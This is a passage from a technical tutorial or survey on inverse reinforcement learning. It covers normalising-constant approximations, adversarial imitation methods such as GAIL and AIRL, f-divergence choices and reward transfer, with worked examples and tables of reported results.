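For example, suppose a robot hand stops at 9, 10 and 11 cm in three demonstrations, and the candidate reward is −(k/2)(u − c)². This reward is quadratic, so the formula is exact. The likelihood is highest at c = 10 (the average position) and k = 1.5 (one divided by the variance).

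The approximation assumes that the demonstrator has found a local optimum, where any small change to the actions would lower the total reward. It does not account for better trajectories far from the demonstrated one. If the reward had a second peak of the same width but 5 units higher, the true Z would be about 149 times the approximate one. Levine and Koltun consider this an advantage when demonstrators are only locally skilled, such as a driver who takes every bend perfectly on a poor route. In their navigation tests with locally optimal examples, their method found the right policy, but standard maximum entropy did not, however many examples it had. However, their method learns nothing from a demonstrator's choice between distant alternatives, such as a toll road and a free road that takes ten minutes longer. The way a driver handles bends is little evidence of which road they would choose.

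The formula fails if the demonstration lies in a valley of the reward, since the determinant may then be negative and have no logarithm. To prevent this, Levine and Koltun start with an artificial reward term that creates a peak at every demonstration, then gradually reduce it to zero. The reward features also need to be smooth. When they learned rewards from people driving a simulated car, the aggressive style transferred well, with an average speed of 158.1 km/h against the human's 158.2. The match was poorer for a driver who tailgated other cars, with an average of 97.5 km/h against the human's 115.3.

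### Better samples or a simpler objective

More recently, Mehrdad and colleagues moved further from the importance-sampling estimate by generating samples with an optimal-control solver, a program that computes the best trajectory for a given cost function. Early in training the cost is wrong, so the solver's trajectories contain informative mistakes, such as moving straight through an obstacle. The method compares the demonstration with these trajectories, weighting each by exp(−difference in cost). These are not importance weights, because the solver does not draw trajectories at random and there is no μ to divide by. The sum of the weights therefore does not estimate Z over all trajectories, and raising the demonstration's probability within a small set does not guarantee that the solver will reproduce it using the learned cost. To compensate, the method accepts a change to the cost only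 if the solver's next trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or cost.

On a simulated robot arm with seven joints and four obstacles, the method needed 14 samples, compared with 20 and 55 for two methods based on local sampling. Its trajectory had a true cost of 8.6, compared with 8.9 for the better of the other two and 7.6 for the optimum. After the obstacles and the goal moved, its trajectory had twice the cost of the optimum, although it avoided the obstacles and the "optimal" trajectory hit them. The demonstrations came from a solver with known cost weights, so these results do not show how the method handles inconsistent human demonstrations.

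*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the objective so that the reward can be updated after every observation of the expert. It replaces the logarithm of the average weight with the average of the logarithms, which leaves the average reward of the demonstrations minus that of the samples. If rewards and proposal probabilities stay within fixed limits, the two objectives differ by at most a constant, apart from terms that do not depend on θ. This constant can be large, for example 18.6 when the logarithms of the weights span a range of 20.

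The three-route version of this objective increases without bound when the proposal is fixed and uniform. The objective's gradient is correct only when the samples come from the current model, so the method must retrain the policy after each update. The method also penalises large changes to the parameters.

The table gives average rewards over all training episodes in 12 runs, on a scale where the expert scores 1. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot, and Hopper is a simulated hopping robot.

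| Method | MountainCar | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive method | 0.68 ± 0.32 | 0.50 ± 0.59 | 0.80 ± 0.11 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.25 ± 0.19 | −0.23 ± 1.27 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |

Averaging over all episodes favours methods that learn quickly. The recursive method also uses second derivatives to choose its steps, so the new objective may not be the main reason for the gain. The method compares each expert observation with only one sample, but the controller that produces the sample simulates between 500 and 3,500 trajectories on these tasks.

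### Step-level rewards for language models

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The normalising constant is still hard to estimate because the texts are long. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for each token from solutions written by a stronger model, and alternates between updating this reward and training the smaller model that serves as the proposal. The weight of a sampled solution is exp(R) divided by its probability under the smaller model. If two solutions have the same reward but their log-probabilities differ by 10, a modest gap for texts of several hundred tokens, the less probable one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other.

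*rePIRL* computes the weights from logarithms to avoid numerical errors, but this doesn't make them more even. It also changes the estimate itself in two ways. The loss uses the average reward per token instead of the total, to discourage reward hacking. The method also treats the smaller model's correct solutions as extra demonstrations and keeps only its failed ones as samples. The researchers found this made training much more stable. However, the second term of the gradient then averages over failures instead of over the trajectory model, and the method needs an answer key. The learned reward therefore reflects both the demonstrator's behaviour and the correct answers.

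The researchers used 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems, with four solutions to each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, with a combination of the learned reward and a reward for correct answers.

| Training | Mathematics, average score | Coding, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 38.4 | 35.5 |
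| *rePIRL* | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Adding the learned reward clearly improves on using the answer key alone, though more than a third of the gain in mathematics comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, training the policy on the learned reward alone raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 13.6 points. The full method took 13.3 hours to train that model on mathematics, compared with 9 hours using answers only.

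### Signs of a bad proposal

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few samples have nearly all the weight | The proposal is far from the model, or trajectories are long | Retrain the policy more often and change the reward in smaller steps |
| Ẑ jumps when a new batch arrives | The proposal rarely produces high-reward trajectories | Mix in demonstrations and use the average probability of all the sources in the weights |
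| The log-likelihood keeps rising or exceeds its possible maximum | The reward of the demonstrations is rising without affecting Ẑ | Add the demonstrations to every batch and draw more samples |
| Weights are even, but a planner finds strange behaviour with a high reward | The samples miss part of the space | Add the planner's trajectories to the samples and refit |
| The reward is close to zero although the behaviour is clearly purposeful | Missing weights have turned the proposal into the reference distribution | Restore the weights |
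| The policy produces almost identical trajectories | Policy training leaves out entropy | Add the entropy term |

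## Replacing the normalising constant with a classifier

A classifier can compare demonstrations with a learner's behaviour without computing Z. Mix equal numbers of demonstrations and trajectories from the learner, and train the classifier to output D(τ), the probability that a trajectory is a demonstration. The standard training loss is the cross-entropy,

L = −E_data[ln D(τ)] − E_learner[ln(1 − D(τ))]

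If μ(τ) is the learner's probability of producing a trajectory, that trajectory contributes −p_data(τ) ln D − μ(τ) ln(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D(τ) = p_data(τ) / [p_data(τ) + μ(τ)], so ln[D/(1 − D)] = ln[p_data(τ)/μ(τ)]

The odds that the ideal classifier assigns are therefore the density ratio. In the three-route example, suppose the learner chooses uniformly.

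| Route | Demonstrations | Learner | D | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.643 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.474 | −0.105 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.231 | −1.204 |

An observer who knows the learner's probabilities can add their logarithm, −1.099, to each log ratio to get the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With only three routes, counting trips would be easier. A classifier becomes useful when no trajectory occurs twice, because it can generalise from similar trajectories.

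### Z as one more learned number

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* builds the reward into the classifier. In the formula for D, the trajectory model takes the place of p_data, and the log-odds become

ln[D/(1 − D)] = R_θ(τ) − c + ln q(τ) − ln μ(τ)

The parameter c stands for ln Z, but training adjusts it freely along with θ. If q comes from the dynamics alone, the dynamics cancel as before, leaving the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the learner's actions.

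At the best value of c, the derivative of the loss is zero, which means that E_data[D] + E_learner[D] = 1. Writing out D and rearranging gives

e^c = E_mix[ q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) / (½ q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ))/e^c + ½ μ(τ)) ]

where E_mix is the average over the mixed batch. This is the importance-sampling estimate of Z from the previous section, with demonstrations making up half of the samples. The same substitution works for the reward:

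−∇L = E_data[∇R_θ(τ)] − 2 E_mix[D(τ) ∇R_θ(τ)]

The condition on c makes the weights 2D average to one over the batch, so the second term is a weighted average of ∇R_θ. These are the importance weights, and the result is the estimated maximum entropy gradient.

The classifier can fit the constant c as a free parameter, which maximum likelihood cannot do, because a very negative c would push D towards 1 for the learner's trajectories as well as the demonstrations and so raise the loss. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation relies on the same effect, but uses a fixed distribution instead of a learner that improves.

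With a uniform learner, the three-route classifier settles at θ = 0.858 and Z = 0.676, while the true normalising constant for that θ is 0.680. Maximum likelihood gave θ = 0.834. The two estimates of θ differ slightly because no single θ fits the data exactly and the classifier gives the errors different weights from maximum likelihood. Once the learner takes the routes in the same proportions as the model, the classifier also gives θ = 0.834.

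The learner trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals R_θ(τ) − c minus the log-probabilities of its own actions. On average, this is R_θ(τ) plus the policy's entropy, minus a constant, as in guided cost learning. The procedure is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator (here the policy) and a classifier train against each other.

The equivalence holds only if the observer can compute the learner's probability for each trajectory, c is at its best value for the current reward, and the gradient treats the denominators of the importance weights as constants. The derivation also assumes deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics the cancellation still works, but the classifier then fits a trajectory model that overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes.

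The proof came without experiments. When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. They found that a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. Long demonstrations are too easy to tell from the learner's trajectories. If a trip has 20 legs with the same three routes on each, the ideal classifier gives odds of about 55 to 1 that a typical demonstration came from the demonstrator rather than from a learner that picks routes uniformly at random. With 100 legs, the odds are about 500 million to 1.

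### Classifying single steps

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare single state-action pairs. They work with the occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Ho and Ermon prove that inferring an unrestricted reward by maximum causal entropy and then training a policy on it recovers the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. The reward values are the Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair.

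Exact matching is no use with a limited number of recordings, since the policy would have to avoid every pair that the recordings happen to lack. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise the mismatch, using the lowest loss a classifier can achieve as the measure. Up to a constant, this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average (the next section covers the choice of divergence). Their algorithm, known as GAIL, repeats three steps:

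1. Run the current policy to collect state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the classifier to separate them from the demonstrator's pairs.
3. Improve the policy using the classifier's output as the reward, with a limit on how far the policy can move.

On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the demonstrator on the true reward.

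GAIL produces a good policy but no reusable reward. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the ideal classifier outputs ½ for every pair, so the log ratio is zero everywhere and again gives the all-zero reward.

Before convergence, the classifier's output is informative only near the current policy, and Ho and Ermon call it a "local cost function". In the three-route example, the log ratios for the uniform learner are highest for route 1, so a learner that fully maximised them would take route 1 every morning. The next classifier would then give route 1 a log ratio of ln 0.6 = −0.511 and the other two routes unbounded log ratios, so the learner would abandon route 1. With steps this large, training can oscillate indefinitely. GAIL limits the size of each policy step, though Ho and Ermon say they do this to keep noise in the gradient estimate from changing the policy too much.

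The reward-based classifier is less prone to this in principle. Its ideal reward is ln p_data plus a constant, whatever the learner does, because the classifier's formula already accounts for the learner's probabilities. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* suggests that this independence from the learner could make training much more stable.

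Rawat and Rust defend adversarial methods on statistical grounds, citing a 2023 proof that, with enough data, training against a logistic classifier is equivalent to matching a set of averages with the best possible weights. The classifier thus selects the features that an analyst would otherwise choose by hand. However, the result assumes that the classifier is close to its optimum, which it may never reach if training oscillates. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) still lists instability among the problems of these methods, along with mode collapse, in which the learner reproduces only some of the demonstrated behaviours.

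### Separating the reward from the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues developed, also classifies single steps but keeps a reward inside the classifier:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)]

At the optimum, D is ½ and π is the demonstrator's policy, so f(s,a) is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. This reward is no longer flat, but it only encodes the demonstrator's policy. It equals the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q and V are soft values.

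Suppose a left turn at a junction leads to a shop worth 2, and a right turn leads to a dead end worth 0. A Boltzmann driver turns left 88 per cent of the time, so f is −0.127 for left and −2.127 for right. If roadworks swap the two destinations, a driver trained on f still turns left 88 per cent of the time, which now leads to the dead end. A driver trained on a reward of 2 for being at the shop would turn right 88 per cent of the time.

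To recover a reward of this second kind, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and the terms with h are shaping terms. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding shaping terms to a reward does not change which policy is best. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted shaping terms cancel in pairs and leave only −h(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory that starts from the same state. Ideally, training fits h to the value function and g to the true reward, and the observer keeps g afterwards.

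*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out when g equals the true reward plus a constant. The true reward and g must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and training must reach an exact equilibrium. The environment must also be decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state, and in a decomposable environment, chains of these links connect all the states.

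Gleave and Toyer show that a simple grid can fail this test. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard and every move leads to an adjacent square, white squares lead only to black ones and vice versa, so no chain links the two colours. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from the reward of every white square and adding 0.9 to that of every black one leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. But if the agent could later stay in place, the altered reward would give it an incentive to wait on a black square. Adding a "stay" action to the training environment removes the ambiguity.

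Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks are decomposable. They also point out that AIRL is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum the proof requires, and that many environments are stochastic.

### Testing the reward in a changed environment

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment, then using it to train a new policy in another. In the first test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the opening in the wall moved to the other side. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to move forward after the researchers shrunk and disabled two of its legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

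| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, original policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory classifier, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one in the maze, and it got the ant crawling on its hind legs, although with less than half the score of the true reward. But restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the task doesn't change. On the unmodified HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward based on states and actions, but 892 with a state-only reward.

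Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the framework and attribute the poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithms used inside it. They replace decomposability with the requirement that P − I have rank |S| − 1, where P is the table of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy and |S| is the number of states. They show that large random tables almost always meet this requirement.

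But that condition is too weak. If there are two states, A and B, and each always leads to the other, the matrix P − I has rank 1, as required, yet the agent has no choices, so every reward fits its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh samples from the current policy, which makes training steadier, and then training the new policy with an algorithm that reuses old samples. They report much better transfer with this combination.

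Another remedy is to observe two demonstrators with the same reward in environments with different dynamics. Earlier work gave conditions under which this guarantees that the recovered reward transfers, assuming full knowledge of both policies. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove that those conditions are not enough when the observer has only demonstrations.

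### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward can itself favour certain behaviour. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares three common choices. The reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while ln D is never positive, which encourages it to end the episode early, even by falling over. AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), can have either sign.

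In their example, a demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The ideal classifier gives D = ½ for the step from 1 to 2, D = 0 for the step back and D = ⅔ for the step to the goal. Under −ln(1 − D), these steps earn 0.693, 0 and 1.099. With γ = 0.99, the learner's route earns 2.44 in total and the direct route only 1.78, so the reward favours the detour even though the classifier gives the step back zero probability of coming from the demonstrator. AIRL's formula would penalise that step without limit.

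AIRL has a related problem early in training. The classifier easily recognises an untrained policy, so most rewards are negative. Ending the episode implicitly gives a reward of zero, so the agent often learns to end it quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by adding a final state that the agent never leaves and learning a reward for it too. They also reuse old samples, which cut the number of simulator steps by a factor of about ten on average. GAIL had needed as many as 25 million steps.

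The extra state doesn't help in every task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that an episode may end in success or failure. If most of the reward comes from reaching the final state, the agent may learn to end the episode without completing the task.

These biases can also make a method look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer note that in Hopper, the hopping-robot task, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on fixed-length episodes.

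### AIRL with supervision

Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, tested AIRL on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They learned a reward from over a million recorded decisions by strong amateurs and professionals, then trained a new player on that reward alone. Against an opponent trained with its winnings as the reward, the AIRL player lost 693 ± 34 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, where professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

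Hybrid-AIRL makes three changes. It adds a behavioural cloning term to the policy's objective. It adds random noise to the learner's actions before they are passed to the classifier, so that the classifier still receives examples of poor play as the learner improves. When the true rewards of the demonstrations are available, it also fits the learned reward to them, but the poker experiment did not use this option. The player trained on the resulting reward won 96 ± 14 thousandths per hand against the same opponent.

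The same researchers varied the weight on cloning in MountainCar. A weight of about 0.1 helped, while relying on cloning alone made the results worse. Plain AIRL learned a reward that strongly favoured pushing right, so a car trained on it never rocked back and forth to gain momentum. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured each action in a suitable part of the state space.

The poker result shows that the learned reward is useful for training, but not that it describes what the players wanted. Hybrid-AIRL uses the version of f that depends on states and actions, which at its optimum contains the same information as the demonstrator's policy. Silue and colleagues acknowledge that Hybrid-AIRL has no theoretical guarantee of transfer. They compared it only with AIRL. The recordings also contained no folds, because players do not reveal the cards they fold.

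AIRL's split into reward and shaping remains in use, for example in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026). Other researchers have moved away from the adversarial loop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward only at the end of training, and its rewards led to the best or nearly best performance on most of its maze and robot-kitchen tasks.

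For language models, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) keeps the classifier but limits it to a small set of named properties of a response. People can then inspect which properties raise the reward, which is impossible with a classifier that can use any feature of the text. The method refits the classifier as the model changes, so the reward remains relative to the current policy.

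## Choosing which divergence to minimise

The choice of divergence matters most when no candidate reward can reproduce the demonstrations. Suppose demonstrators steer round an obstacle at position 0. Half pass near −1 and half near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The candidate rewards have the form −(k/2)(x − c)², so the trajectory model is a Gaussian, which has one peak, while the data have two.

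Forward KL is lowest when the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data, which are 0 and about 1. If the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, 38 per cent of trips drawn from this model hit it, although no demonstrator did. Reverse KL is lowest when the Gaussian covers only the demonstrations on one side of the obstacle.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, spread 1.005 | 1.61 | 18.2 |
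| Centre +1, spread 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages ln(data/model) over the demonstrations, so it is very large for a model that misses half of them. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound. If a share a of the data falls in some region and the model assigns that region probability b, forward KL is at least a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)], which grows without limit as b approaches zero. Reverse KL averages ln(model/data) over the model's own behaviour. The one-sided model always passes at +1, where it has twice the probability density of the data, so its reverse KL is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

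Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the distinction to a 2005 paper by Thomas Minka.

Reverse KL is the better choice for someone who only needs a car that avoids the obstacle. But neither reward correctly describes what the demonstrators want. The forward-KL reward is highest on the obstacle. The reverse-KL reward, with c = 1 and k = 100, is 200 units lower at −1 than at +1, although half the demonstrators pass at −1. A better reward, such as −50(|x| − 1)², solves the problem under either divergence. It depends only on the distance from the obstacle, has two peaks and fits the data almost perfectly.

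The choice of divergence hardly matters when the model can nearly fit the data. In the three-route example, forward KL gives θ = 0.834 and reverse KL gives 0.839. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related argument about language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards. A model can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, but spreading its probability correctly over all valid answers is much harder. If it can't do that, training tends to push it towards a few answers.

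### A family of divergences

Both KL divergences belong to the family of f-divergences. With p for the data and q for the model,

D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)),

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Writing u for the ratio p(x)/q(x), the common cases are

| Divergence | f(u) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | u ln u |
| Reverse KL | −ln u |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)] |
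| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It never exceeds ln 2, even when one distribution assigns zero probability to part of the other. In the obstacle example, it is about 0.40 for the wide Gaussian and 0.22 for the one-sided Gaussian, so minimising it leads to picking a side, though in other problems it leads to covering both.

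The definition contains probabilities that an observer usually doesn't know. A variational form replaces them with averages over samples. Let f*(t) be the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u, so that f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t) for every t. Now set u = p(x)/q(x), let t be the output φ(x) of any function, multiply by q(x) and sum over x:

D_f(p ‖ q) ≥ E_p[φ(x)] − E_q[f*(φ(x))]

An observer can estimate the right-hand side from demonstrations and learner samples, and train a neural network φ to maximise it. Arenz and Neumann (2020) note in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that the best φ is the derivative of f at the density ratio, the same ratio that a classifier estimates.

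For forward KL, f*(t) = exp(t − 1). If the three-route learner chooses uniformly, the true divergence is 0.201. The estimate is zero when the network outputs 1 for every route, 0.154 when it outputs 1 + ½ ln(p/q), and 0.201 when it outputs the ideal φ = 1 + ln(p/q). Apart from sampling error, an undertrained network therefore makes the learner look closer to the demonstrator than it is.

### Trajectories, state-action pairs or states

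The x in these formulas can be a whole trajectory, a state-action pair or a state. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) proves that the divergence between trajectories is at least as large as either the divergence between state-action pairs or the divergence between states, because dropping information can reduce a divergence but never increase it.

For example, suppose a commuter picks one of two equally good routes at random each morning and takes the other home. A learner that tosses a coin for each journey uses every road equally often, so its state-action divergence from the commuter is zero. The forward KL between their full days is ln 2, because half of the learner's days use the same route twice. A divergence between state distributions distinguishes even fewer behaviours. It is zero for two people who walk round a lake in opposite directions,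 because they spend the same time at every point on the path.

| Match | Data on the demonstrator | Differences it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Full sequences of states and actions | None |
| State-action pairs | Pairs, in any order | Habits that depend on earlier choices |
| States | Positions only, or a hand-drawn target | Which actions led to those positions |

State matching suits video without recorded actions. Arenz and Neumann generalise it to any observation that depends on the trajectory. For instance, a robot could match the path of a person's hand with its gripper, even though its joints don't correspond to those in the person's arm.

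The direction of KL also determines whether the learner needs more than recorded demonstrations. In the forward KL between trajectories, the dynamics cancel, leaving the divergence between the demonstrator's and learner's action probabilities, averaged over states the demonstrator visits. Minimising this directly over policies is behavioural cloning, which requires only recordings. Reverse KL averages over states the learner visits, so calculating it directly requires the demonstrator's action probabilities in those states. Ke and colleagues propose asking the demonstrator during training. Estimating the divergence with a classifier instead requires only recordings from the demonstrator, but the learner has to practise in the environment.

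### Two comparisons from 2019

By 2019, adversarial methods had beaten behavioural cloning on many simulated robots, but it was unclear why. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) tested two explanations. One was that adversarial methods match the states the demonstrator visits, while cloning matches only the actions. The other was that mode-seeking divergences suit imitation better than cloning's forward KL.

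To separate the two, they built FAIRL, a version of AIRL for forward KL over state-action pairs. If u is the ratio of the demonstrator's visits to the learner's, AIRL pays ln u and FAIRL pays −u ln u. They trained each method on 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step. With 4 demonstrations, the average scores were

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
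| Behavioural cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

FAIRL beat cloning by as much as AIRL did, so Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that state matching explains most of the advantage. DAgger, which trains the learner on the demonstrator's actions in states the learner reaches, did about as well. Ghasemipour and colleagues left the mode-seeking explanation undecided. Each demonstrator was a single trained policy, so there were no conflicting behaviours to choose between, and they found that with enough tuning either AIRL or FAIRL could perform better.

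FAIRL's results are weaker evidence about forward KL. The average of −u ln u under the learner equals minus the forward KL, but the policy step holds the classifier fixed. Following the gradient of the divergence then requires a reward of u, which is high where the demonstrator goes more often than the learner. FAIRL instead penalises the learner for going there. At a state-action pair that the demonstrator visits four times as often as the learner, AIRL gives a reward of 1.39 and FAIRL gives −5.55. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as the learner covering the demonstrator's behaviour from the outside inwards.

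They also trained policies to match states alone, using targets they drew by hand. A simulated arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder. In a pushing task, lines and points generated by a short script produced some pushing, but much less than ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's own reward.

Ke and colleagues tested how the choice of divergence affects learning from a demonstrator with conflicting habits. In their simplest test, the demonstrator chose actions a and b equally often and never chose c. The learner chose from three policies: one favouring a, one favouring b, and a mixture of all three actions. Minimising reverse KL selected a policy favouring a single habit except when the noise in the controls was high, whereas minimising forward KL or Jensen–Shannon selected the mixture. In a three-by-three grid where the demonstrator went left or right around a bad central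 square, the policy learned with reverse KL went round the square, while those learned with the other two divergences went through it.

These tests exclude the policy that would solve the problem, which is to choose a and b half the time each. Even so, the benefit of reverse KL was smaller when Ke and colleagues trained an adjustable policy by gradient steps. The reverse-KL learner took action a 77 per cent of the time, but it still took c 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for c under forward KL.

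Researchers also disagree about which divergence AIRL minimises. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive that it minimises reverse KL over state-action pairs. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *f-IRL* and classify AIRL as approximately minimising forward KL over trajectories, with biased importance weights. Arenz and Neumann derive AIRL from an upper bound on reverse KL, and say its gradient agrees with the maximum-likelihood gradient only once the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly.

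### A reward gradient for any f-divergence

Most of these methods adjust a policy, but Ni and colleagues adjust the reward. They derive the gradient of any f-divergence between the distribution of states the demonstrator visits and the distribution the trajectory model predicts. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that every trajectory has T steps.

Let ρ_E(s) be the demonstrator's share of time in state s and ρ_θ(s) the model's share. The loss is

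L(θ) = Σ ρ_θ(s) f(ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s)).

Changing θ changes ρ_θ both in front of f and inside it. The product rule gives

∇L = Σ h(u(s)) ∇ρ_θ(s), where h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u) and u(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s).

The model's share of time in s is the average number of visits per trajectory, divided by T. A trajectory's probability changes by

∇p_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) [∇R_θ(τ) − E_model ∇R_θ],

so ∇ρ_θ(s) is the covariance between the number of visits to s and ∇R_θ, divided by T. Adding up over states gives

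∇L = (1/T) · Cov( Σₜ h(u(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ),

with the covariance taken over trajectories from the model. No normalising constant appears, but the model's trajectories must come from a policy trained on the current reward.

For forward KL, h(u) = −u, and for reverse KL, h(u) = 1 − ln u. Since h always falls as u rises, a step against the gradient raises the reward of trajectories through states that the model visits too rarely. If we treat each of the three routes as a state and start from θ = 0, the gradient is −0.50 for forward KL, which matches the earlier likelihood calculation, and −0.60 for reverse KL. A step against either gradient increases the penalty on distance.

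The algorithm, f-IRL, trains a policy on the current reward, uses a classifier to estimate u for each state, updates the reward and repeats. When the learner is far from the demonstrator, the gradient for the reward update is too weak to be useful, so Ni and colleagues mix demonstrations into the trajectories. This biases the gradient until the learner matches the demonstrator.

With reverse KL, the target can also be a set of hand-written state scores that don't sum to one. Normalising them would shift every h(u) by the same constant, which leaves the covariance unchanged.

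The table shows the learned policy's score as a share of the demonstrator's, after training on one demonstration.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| f-IRL, Jensen–Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The methods differ noticeably only on the ant task. With 16 demonstrations, even that gap is small: maximum entropy scores 0.81 and forward KL 0.84. New policies trained from scratch on the final rewards also performed about equally well. In Fu and colleagues' transfer test with the disabled ant, the maximum entropy reward scored 145.5, slightly above f-IRL's 141.1. AIRL scored close to zero on most of the unmodified tasks. Ni and colleagues had replaced its training algorithm with one that reuses old samples,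 and Zhang and colleagues later advised against using such algorithms to learn a reward with AIRL.

### Language models

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, because it trains a model to predict each token of example responses. Text generation has deterministic dynamics, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning therefore minimises forward KL over whole responses.

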